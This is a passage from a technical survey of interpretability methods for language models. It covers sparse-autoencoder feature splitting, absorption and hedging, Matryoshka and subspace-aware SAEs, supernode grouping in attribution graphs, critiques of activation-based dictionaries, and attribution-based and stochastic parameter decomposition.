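Absorption doesn't fit the comparison with a map. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a four-layer model of children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". A dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a latent for female words, but other latents had taken over "Lily" and "Sue". Changing a map's scale should add or remove detail throughout, but the larger dictionary's latent for female words has gaps at particular names. A user who knows about both "L" latents can combine them, but a user of the latent for female words has no reason to look for the one that fires on "Lily".

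One response is to use a small dictionary for broad concepts, since absorption is less common in small ones. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe a different problem with small dictionaries. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. Feature 1 occurred on a quarter of inputs, and feature 2 occurred on a fifth of those and nowhere else. The latent should have pointed along feature 1 alone, but its inner product with feature 2 was about a quarter as large as its inner product with feature 1. With only one latent, reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly.

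They call this hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, and so mixing it into the latent doesn't make the latent fire more often. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. When feature 2 was less common with feature 1 than without it, the latent took on a negative amount of feature 2.

To look for hedging in real models, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If the old latents had contained parts of the new ones, their directions should shift as those parts move to the new latents. On Gemma-2-2B, this shift was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In another case, a single added latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most to it tracked "rel", an attribute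 that such links use. Small dictionaries therefore tend to blend features and large ones tend to leave gaps, so choosing a resolution doesn't guarantee a clean set of features.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues think that training is to blame for these failures. They describe the problems of large SAEs as "not fundamental limitations, but rather artifacts of myopic training objectives". Their alternative is the Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, which trains dictionaries of several sizes at once. The smallest consists of the first few latents, the next contains those and some more, and the last contains them all. Training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors,

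Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The smaller dictionaries can't rely on later latents to fill their gaps.

The earlier example of "short", whose activation is the parent direction p plus the child direction q, shows why this discourages absorption. In this example, the parent's latent is in the small dictionary and the child's latent is in the large one. If the parent's latent fires on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs p and has a squared error of 1. If the child's latent absorbs this case, the parent's latent does not fire and the small dictionary has an error of 2. The large dictionary can reconstruct the activation perfectly either way. Absorption now adds 1 to the loss whenever "short" occurs, which is more than it subtracts by improving sparsity unless the sparsity penalty is strong.

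The main test, on Gemma-2-2B, compared a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK, a standard design that fixes the average number of active latents. The Matryoshka SAE had a dictionary of 65,536 latents with five nested sizes, the smallest being 2,048. At an L0 of 40, its first-letter absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and still kept a general latent for female names that had no gaps.

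These are large improvements with modest drawbacks, but later evaluations are more mixed. Matryoshka SAEs had also beaten every alternative on two measures of how cleanly latents separate concepts. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether detectors for other classes still work. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) removes latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, and checks whether a biased classifier improves. Chanin found both measures unreliable. When the test removed 50 or more latents, TPP scores fell as SAEs received more training. At its standard setting, SCR gave a perfect dictionary for artificial data a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, so these findings don't cast doubt on its drop from 0.49 to 0.05.

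Dalili and Mahdavi pose a more direct challenge. They trained their own Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller language model. With 24,576 latents, these had more first-letter absorption on average than two plain designs at all three sparsity levels. At an L0 of 120, the rate was 37.5%, compared with 25.3% for BatchTopK and 21.7% for TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input. Matryoshka did better than both on families of concepts such as months and countries at two of the three levels. The networks and dictionary sizes differed from the original test, and Dalili and Mahdavi were testing a rival method, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier one, but it casts doubt on whether nesting reduces absorption in every network.

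Artificial data let researchers test SAEs against known features, which real networks don't provide. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features, about two thirds of them arranged in hierarchies. Among five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes given the correct labels. Every feature in these data is a single direction, so SAEs fall short even when their main assumption holds. The ranking is good evidence that nesting helps with hierarchies, though the data contain the kind of structure that nesting assumes.

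Hedging probably explains part of the remaining gap. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, and training can lower their error by tilting the latent for p towards q. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes giving the inner levels less weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, hedging and absorption almost cancelled when the inner level had a weight of 0.25. Hedging returned at a much higher weight, and absorption at zero. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores, but no single weight can always cancel both errors. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also attributes a large reduction in splitting and absorption to nesting, and looks for ways to make latents less redundant and their meanings more stable.

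### Latents with several directions

Nesting targets hierarchies, but a feature such as the ring of months needs a different repair. Dalili and Mahdavi propose the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, or SASA, which replaces single latents with groups. Each group has r directions and produces a vector of r numbers for every activation. SASA keeps the s groups with the longest vectors and sets the rest to zero. An active group counts only once toward this limit of s, even if it uses all its directions. One group can therefore represent the whole ring of months, and covering the ring with many separate latents no longer makes the representation sparser.

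A further penalty discourages groups from using more directions than they need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, every optimal solution puts the whole feature in one group. The proof requires that only one group is active, the group has enough directions and the penalty is not too strong. It doesn't cover activations that contain several features, as language model activations usually do.

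In their main experiment, every design had 24,576 directions on GPT-2 Small. SASA arranged them in groups of six and kept 20 groups active, for an L0 of 120.

| Measure | SASA | Best of the three other designs |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption in ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predictive performance kept | 98.7% | 99.7% |
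| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The third row tests whether the unit that detects, say, weekdays also reveals which weekday the text mentions. Each design could use up to six directions for this. SASA's large lead suggests that its groups keep together related values that other dictionaries scatter. The last row measures how well a short description of a latent or group predicts when it fires. SASA does worse here, perhaps because a group that covers several related values is harder to summarise.

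Removing a SASA group can also have a fairly specific effect on the network. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral-7B prompts that name a month and then repeat the sentence up to the point where the month should come again. When they removed the part of the activation along the directions of the group that best detects months, the probability of a month name coming next fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Doing the same with the weekday group only lowered it to 84.7%.

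SASA's advantage over ordinary SAEs varies with the settings. At an L0 of 60, BatchTopK had slightly less first-letter absorption than SASA. The training also differed slightly, since the ordinary SAEs did not use SASA's input normalisation.

Researchers must choose the width of the groups before training, which is a bigger difficulty. In a smaller dictionary with an L0 of 30, reducing the width from six to two cut first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised absorption in concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%. Narrow groups also allow more groups to be active at once, so width may not be the only cause of these changes. The penalty on extra directions is meant to make the choice of width less important, but it only partly succeeds. In an artificial test with groups of ten directions, it reduced the number of directions that one-dimensional features effectively used from 7.1 to 4.2,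 when the correct number was one.

Groups can also combine too much. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's space. The group could represent one calendar feature, or several features that happened to fit into six dimensions.

Both repairs make assumptions about how features are organised. Matryoshka SAEs assume that general features are the ones that help a small dictionary most with reconstruction. SASA assumes that a feature occupies a flat subspace whose dimension is no larger than the group size. Either assumption may be reasonable for many features, but training will produce a dictionary of the assumed form even if the network isn't organised that way.

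### Grouping latents after training

Another option is to leave the dictionary as it is and combine split latents during the analysis. The circuit-tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues produces an attribution graph for each prompt, in which the nodes are active latents and the links show how much one contributes to another. Analysts then group latents that seem to play the same role into a supernode. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could answer in two steps, going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. If the dictionary has five latents for Texas, an analyst can treat them as one supernode and add up their links, so the number of Texas latents matters little.

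Grouping latents into supernodes requires a judgement about which roles count as the same. *ADAG* (2026) points out that because people had done this by hand, it was unclear what makes a good supernode. It chooses criteria to suit its intended uses and automates the grouping. Two latents go together only if similar inputs drive them and they have similar effects on the output, so latents that respond to the same text but push the output in opposite directions stay separate.

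A quicker method is to give a language model written descriptions of the latents and let it form the groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that the resulting supernodes were as interpretable as those made by people. On two-step questions about capitals, the method found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts. This saves a lot of work, but whoever writes the instructions still has to judge how latents should be grouped. According to the full paper (2026), the prompts instruct the model to prefer specific labels to broad ones, use names of fewer than five words, keep latents for a concept separate from latents that promote saying the word, and usually leave grammatical patterns ungrouped. These rules are sensible for making a graph readable, but preferring specific labels already settles how finely to divide a concept, which is the question that splitting raised.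 Matching human annotators on interpretability is also weak evidence that the network itself treats a group as a unit.

Absorption can also cause errors in this kind of grouping. Gemma's latent for "short" also supplies the word's first letter, but a method that relies on descriptions would probably group it with latents for words about length, even when the question is about spelling. Grouping by effects on the output is more likely to place it correctly, but only on prompts where the spelling matters.

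Supernodes do have the advantage of being testable. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring latents, lets users build a simplified graph from their own hypotheses and then observe the effect of changing a whole supernode's strength. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its supernodes with random groups because the field has no standard grouping method to compare against. According to an earlier account of the method, it groups latents by their responses to test prompts after a person has approved the list of concepts. Beating random groups is a fairly low bar, since a supernode with four of the five Texas latents, or with all five and one for Dallas, would probably pass as well.

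## The view that activations alone cannot show which features a model uses

Researchers can repair splitting by retraining a dictionary or regrouping its latents only if they can tell which units the network uses. Some critics argue that the activations of a single layer don't contain this information. On their view, a dictionary fitted to one layer will tend to find features of the activations, which may differ from the features of the model.

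Features of the activations capture the statistical structure of the activations at a particular layer. One way to define them precisely is as the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are those along which the network's own computations are organised. They can be defined precisely using a graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and a link wherever one feature helps to compute another. The features of the model are the ones that make this graph as simple as possible, with few links and separate parts for separate jobs.

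The claim applies to any method that decomposes one layer in isolation, including SAEs, principal component analysis and the study of single neurons. Transcoders are exempt because they also learn from what a layer does to its input. The critics support the claim with four constructed examples, all simple enough to determine exactly what the network uses.

### Structure in the data that the network ignores

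Suppose a network computes some function of two numbers, x and y. In the data, every pair falls on one complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activations still trace out a version of the curve because its inputs do. A researcher who studied those activations would find the curve and might think it was important. Real text contains far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn, so many of them probably reach the activations without the network using them.

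Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model described each latent, and the team scored how well the description predicted where the latent would fire. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. Much of what makes a latent readable must therefore come from the text and the network's basic design. However, latents in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. So some latents clearly reflect learning, but a good description doesn't show which ones.

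Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs that had some parts held at or near random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether changing latents makes targeted edits to a model's answers. One partly random design kept each latent's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This limit is looser than it sounds, because a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. The result casts more doubt on the tests than on the dictionaries, because if a partly random dictionary can pass, passing is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the network's features.

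### Latents that don't match the network's features

Even when a network uses the structure in its activations, a dictionary may divide that structure differently than the network does. Suppose the activations lie on a curve that winds through ten dimensions, and the network uses 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely where later computations need precision. An SAE with 500 latents will instead cut the curve into short segments, with only a few latents active at any point.

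If half of the network's directions covered one twentieth of the curve, the network would have 50 directions there and an evenly spaced dictionary would have 25 latents. Over the rest of the curve, the network would have 50 and the dictionary 475. To match the network, a researcher would need to add latents in the first part and merge them in the rest, but the activations alone don't show where to do either. A curve of this general kind exists in GPT-2 Small, where SAEs trained on the input to the first layer find a family of latents for a token's position in the text.

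The network described earlier stores colour and shape separately, with two possible colours and two possible shapes, and its later layers read them independently. An SAE with four latents can have one latent for each colour and each shape, which gives an L0 of 2, or one for each combination, which gives an L0 of 1. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so sparsity favours the combinations, and adjusting λ doesn't help. Researchers could design an SAE to favour separate variables, but they would first have to know that the network has them.

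The critics acknowledge that sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. Suppose that three features from one family and three from another are active at once, and that a combined latent fires whenever both its members are present. Separate latents then give an L0 of 6 and combined ones an L0 of 9. With k active members in each family, the totals are 2k and k², so the separate features are sparser once k reaches 3, and a well-tuned SAE should find them. But the network might still be using the combinations, perhaps because they suit its later computations. Sparsity therefore doesn't show which form the network uses, even when it favours the right one.

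In the remaining example, an MLP takes a number x and approximates x² with a hidden layer of ten neurons. Each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten results. Later layers receive only that sum, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations affects them.

A three-neuron version shows why an SAE would probably miss the direction that matters. Its neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), with output weights of 1, 2 and 2.

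| x | Neuron activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The output is the inner product of the activation with (1, 2, 2), so later layers use that direction. But the first neuron always has the largest value, so no activation points that way. An SAE learns directions that help reconstruct activations, so it is unlikely to learn this one.

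A researcher could solve this small case by looking at the output weights. That becomes much harder if a layer has 40,000 neurons and computes 80,000 functions of this kind, each with ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron then takes part in 20 functions on average. The functions' ten-dimensional spaces overlap, and each may contain only one direction that later layers use. An SAE would also find many of the other directions. These would look meaningful because each would respond mostly to one function's inputs, but their effects on the next layer would seem very complicated.

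### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

To see whether real dictionaries have problems like those in these examples, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

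They trained eight SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, the latent has supplied something that was missing. If adding it raises the error, the combined dictionary represents the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace its counterparts instead. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by direction, counting a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

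The dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete as well as coarse, which a simple account of splitting wouldn't predict. Other latents from the larger dictionary could replace latents in the smaller one, which usually lowered L0. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents. A latent that had split off from a broad one should resemble only that latent, whereas one for a combination like "blue square" should resemble two.

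Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of one of their dictionaries. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. One of the original latents responded to Albert Einstein, and its meta-latents covered scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model used descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to pick that latent out of five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in similar directions to the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

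This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries have parts that people can recognise. It is less clear that the network uses them as parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. A network could also have a single unit for Einstein whose direction lies near those of related concepts. The capital "E" is a more convincing part, because it resembles the "starts with S" direction inside Gemma's latent for "short", which the network used for spelling. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

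Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sparse sums of atomic features, and prove that a dictionary of limited size should then recover the most common ones if researchers choose the sparsity well. Larger dictionaries should keep these features and add rarer ones. A broad feature that disappears through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its narrower versions.

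They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. The two largest dictionary sizes best recovered every level of three hierarchies, which covered word beginnings, places and species. In some cases, however, a general feature faded at middle sizes and then returned. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents.

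These findings make splitting look more like a stage that dictionaries pass through, at least in embedding models. They don't answer the critics' main objection, because a stable feature of the activations might still not be the unit that later layers use. The proof that the atomic dictionary is unique also assumes that every combination of features occurs, up to the maximum number that can be active together. It therefore doesn't apply to the example with colours and shapes, where red and blue never occur together and the sparsest dictionary is the wrong one.

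### The arrangement of latents

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that even a perfect dictionary would not explain how the feature directions are arranged. If superposition were a complete explanation, someone could build an equivalent layer from a list of the features, the inputs that activate them and almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions, adjusted at most for how often features coincide. But the directions for the days of the week form a circle in the right order, and maps of latents show detailed regions of related meaning. Feature splitting is further evidence that the arrangement matters, since a narrow latent's position depends on its meaning.

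The post compares this with an imaginary space in which every sentence is a point and distance reflects difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about other boats. The points would form clusters, but only as a by-product of how the space arranges meaning. If SAE latents are like those clusters, a better theory might explain why SAEs work so well without treating latents as the network's units. Apollo Research also says that researchers may only need to add something to the theory of superposition, or that each circle and cluster may need its own explanation.

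Superposition can explain more of this geometry than the post suggests. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy model features that tended to occur together, it kept them perpendicular if it had room and otherwise placed them as close together as possible. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found similar behaviour with real text. They trained a version of the toy model to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears more often with December and February than with August, so overlap between neighbouring months can help the model reconstruct them. "December" likewise helps it reconstruct "Christmas". Words with related meanings also formed clusters, most clearly when the compressed vector had few dimensions or when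 training penalised large weights.

Other patterns appear without any such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no pair of cities appeared twice. The network's internal vectors for the cities contained a map of the United States. The network was right 98% of the time, 93% with only the map's two coordinates kept, and 22% with only those coordinates removed. The network calculates with the values in this map, whereas the circle of months comes from how often words occur together. An SAE would return a family of latents for either one. Researchers can check whether an arrangement matches the correlations in the data, but that is much harder in a language model, where both explanations may apply to the same circle.

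### Whether a full list of features would explain a network

A separate criticism concerns what researchers could do with the right features if they had them. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent many features as directions, and it has good support from cases like the Arabic-script latent. The strong form is that networks represent everything this way. If that is true, and people can understand each direction by itself, then a long enough list of latents would explain the whole network. It isn't clear how many researchers would defend this outright, but the proposal to make an AI system safe by listing and checking all its features relies on something close to it.

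One difficulty is that there is no obvious list of simple concepts for the latents to match. For example, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or a kind of dog. Another is that some directions may have a clear function without corresponding to anything in the text. A network might use a direction as a counter, like the one a program needs to repeat a step, and researchers who looked only at the inputs that activate it would struggle to work out its purpose. Even when a direction has an obvious label, most of how the network computes it can remain unexplained. One Arabic latent might respond to letters of the alphabet and another to grammar as well, and the second would be much harder to explain.

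A network might also contain knowledge that no direction represents, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit representation. For example, the chess program AlphaZero can rank one move above another because a long search through possible continuations gave the first move a better score. The reasons for that ranking may not exist anywhere as a separate item. Most language models don't contain a search of this kind, so the example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible.

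These objections weaken guarantees about a network more than they weaken individual discoveries. A latent that reliably indicates deception would be useful whatever else the network contained, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that the network never deceives.

### Using more than one layer

The critics concede that they have no conclusive argument against activation-based methods. Their examples show that one layer's activations can fit several accounts of a network, but they don't show how much a dictionary could learn from other layers.

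For the three neurons that compute x², adding the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is enough to show which feature the model uses. The gradient measures how much the output changes when each neuron's value rises slightly. It is (1, 2, 2) for any x, which is the direction that an SAE would probably miss. In a large network, the gradients change with the input and mix many functions, so researchers would still need a way to separate the functions. Some researchers who have tried to make similar quantities sparse found the training brittle.

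Another option is to train a dictionary to preserve the network's final output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-2 Small with an SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. They trained the SAE to keep the network's predictions unchanged, with no reward for matching the activations. This SAE needed 28 active latents per token to preserve the predictions about as well as an ordinary SAE did with 69. The ordinary SAE's latents were also more tightly clustered, a common sign of splitting. More than half of its active latents therefore seem to represent structure that matters little to the output. This is probably the best direct evidence for the critics' distinction.

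However, two of the new SAEs learned quite different latents when trained from different random starting points, and the activations in later layers no longer resembled the originals. The network was reaching the same output through different computations. To fix this, Braun and colleagues also trained the SAE to preserve the activations of later layers. The latents then became consistent between runs, and L0 rose only to 37. But the clustering returned to nearly the level of an ordinary SAE, with an average similarity between neighbouring latents only 0.04 lower.

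In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how much transcoders improve on SAEs. They built a small language model whose MLPs have 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only eight can be active at once, so each MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and gave both the correct number of latents and the correct L0. The cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest latent averaged 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Information about what the layer does brought the dictionary much closer to the network's own units, but the match was far from exact even under these favourable conditions.

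In ordinary language models, a transcoder can also predict a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines this in six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models by comparing Jacobians, which record how each output changes with each input. In later layers, the transcoders matched the MLP's Jacobian less closely than the MLP's own neurons did, with cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to add a training penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's.

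In some of the constructed examples, a transcoder would learn features the network does not use even if it imitated the layer perfectly. If a layer only rotates the plane containing the unused curve, a transcoder can cut the curve into segments and predict where each one lands, so it will still have latents for the curve. And if several layers keep colour and shape as separate variables, a latent for "blue square" at one layer predicts "blue square" at the next, with the same reduction in L0 as before. Some of the critics have therefore turned to the weights, which determine what the network does with colour and shape however a dictionary divides them.

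## How parameter decomposition works

A network probably doesn't use all of its weights on every input. For example, a language model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue doesn't need that fact to complete a line of Python. In parameter decomposition, researchers write the weights as a sum of parts and try to choose the parts so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. A part counts as unnecessary on an input if researchers can ablate it without changing the output.

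Braun and colleagues treat all the weights of a network as one long vector. Each part, or parameter component, is a vector of the same length, so it can include weights from many neurons and several layers. They look for the network's mechanisms in this space because training adjusts the weight vector, so whatever the network has learned must be in it. They would expect the fact about the sky to correspond to a single direction. Changing the weights along that direction should alter what the model writes about the sky, and removing it should make no difference on other inputs.

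### A matrix with three parts

For example, to read the three features at 120 degrees in a plane, the network multiplies the activation by a matrix with three rows and two columns, where each row is one feature's direction. This matrix is the sum of three simpler matrices, each of which keeps one row and has zeros in the other two.

Each of these simpler matrices has the form uvᵀ, the outer product of two vectors, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Multiplying it by an activation a gives (v·a)u. The dot product v·a measures how much of the direction v the activation contains, and the output is u scaled by that amount. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that all its outputs lie on a single line.

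Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1. The three parts give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. The network needs only the first part for this input. Removing one or both of the others, or shrinking them by any amount, would still give an output of 1, 0, 0. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into rank-one pieces, would return only two pieces for this matrix, and most inputs would need both.

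A part can be unnecessary even when its feature is present. If the three features have strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0, their readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The ReLU sets feature 2's negative reading to zero, so the part that reads feature 2 doesn't affect the output for this input. An SAE that reconstructed the same activation accurately would still have to account for feature 2.

### The four aims

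Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, state four aims for a decomposition:

- The parts sum to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any input.
- Any set of parts that includes the necessary ones is enough to produce the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Requiring the parts to sum to the network's weights ties them to this particular network, since different weights could produce the same outputs. The parts must also be simple because the whole network, taken as a single part, would meet the other three requirements.

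The third aim requires the output to stay the same whether researchers remove all the unnecessary parts together, remove only some of them, or remove them partly. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing but removing one changes the output, so both count as necessary. This is the aim that should prevent splitting. The same group of researchers has developed three methods, each of which enforces it more strictly than the one before.

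### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The first method, from January 2025, is Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It runs the network twice on each input. The first run uses the original weights, and APD estimates how much each component matters using the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. A component gets a high score, called its attribution, if a small change to the weights along its direction would change the output a lot. APD then sums the k components with the highest attributions and runs the network again with that sum as its weights. In practice, Braun and colleagues set the number of active components for a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others.

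Training reduces three losses. The first is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of all the components. The second is the difference between the outputs of the two runs. The third penalises active components that have a high rank or span more layers than necessary.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. One was the toy model of superposition, which stores each feature in a column of its weight matrix. With five features in two dimensions and with 40 features in ten, APD found components that pointed in almost the same directions as these columns, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. But the components were too short, at 89% of the correct length in the smaller model and 94% in the larger one.

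A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons. Its task was to return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ, so it had more functions to compute than neurons, though later work disputes how it does this. The functions were each spread across several neurons, and each neuron was shared by several functions. APD had room for 130 components and found one for each of the 100 functions. Removing half of the components, but none of those for the active inputs, usually changed the output little. But some components also carried part of a second function, and removing those did more damage.

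APD had three weaknesses that limited it to toy models. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Gradients can also be misleading, because they only describe small changes. If a model is almost certain of the next token, a small change to a component may barely affect the prediction, even though removing the component would change it. Finally, researchers have to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses, although they had moved to the weights to avoid a similar choice, the size of a dictionary. When k was too high in the 50-neuron network, APD spread single functions over several components.

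### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

where c numbers the subcomponents. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A mechanism that has a higher rank or extends over several matrices appears as a group of subcomponents that the network uses together.

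SPD also replaces the attributions and the choice of k with a learned prediction. For each subcomponent, a very small neural network takes the reading v·a and returns a number g between 0 and 1, the subcomponent's causal importance on that input. A value of 1 means the subcomponent must stay as it is, and 0 means ablating it by any amount should be harmless.

Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask,

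m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore take any value from g to 1. Take the matrix with three parts again, with only feature 1 present. Partway through training, the causal importances might be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.

| Subcomponent | Causal importance g | Random number r | Mask m | Reading after masking | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
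| Feature 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.35 | 0 |

The correct output is 1, 0, 0, so the whole error comes from the first mask. Training can remove the error by raising the first causal importance to 1, which leaves 1 as the only possible value for that mask. The second mask caused no error, so training can lower the second causal importance to 0 without adding error. Each new draw of random numbers tests another combination of partial ablations.

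The reconstruction loss is the difference between the masked and original outputs. SPD computes it once with masks on every matrix and once with masks on one matrix at a time, because the first version alone is noisy. With only these losses, the predictors could return 1 for everything and nothing would be ablated, so SPD also penalizes the sum of all the values gᵖ, where researchers choose the exponent p. As in APD, a fourth loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

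Bushnaq and colleagues give several reasons why SPD works better than APD. Almost every subcomponent receives a training signal on every input, whereas APD trains only the top k. SPD also doesn't shrink the weights inside a subcomponent, because it has no penalty on their size. A causal importance that is slightly too low does little harm, because a value of 0.95, for example, permits a small ablation without requiring one.

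### What SPD recovered in toy models

On the two toy models of superposition, SPD matched the columns' directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and their lengths to within about 1%. For the five-feature model, SPD had 20 subcomponents available. It used five and reduced the other 15 to almost nothing, so in this case the number used did not depend on the number available.

The team then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, into the middle of the same model. All five features pass through this matrix, which has only two dimensions. SPD found two subcomponents for it, the fewest rank-one matrices that can add up to it. The two directions mean little individually, because many other pairs have the same sum. Together they form one mechanism, which the network needs on almost every input. APD could not find the right parts in this model.

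In the network with 50 neurons, SPD divided the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It divided the matrix that reads from the neurons into 50 subcomponents that were active together, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50. APD had found about 100 separate components in that second matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues believe APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k. They may well be right, since SPD's subcomponents also match the network's use of its neurons more closely. But they were originally unsure of the right answer for this matrix, so this result is weaker evidence for SPD than the result on the toy model of superposition, where the columns are known.

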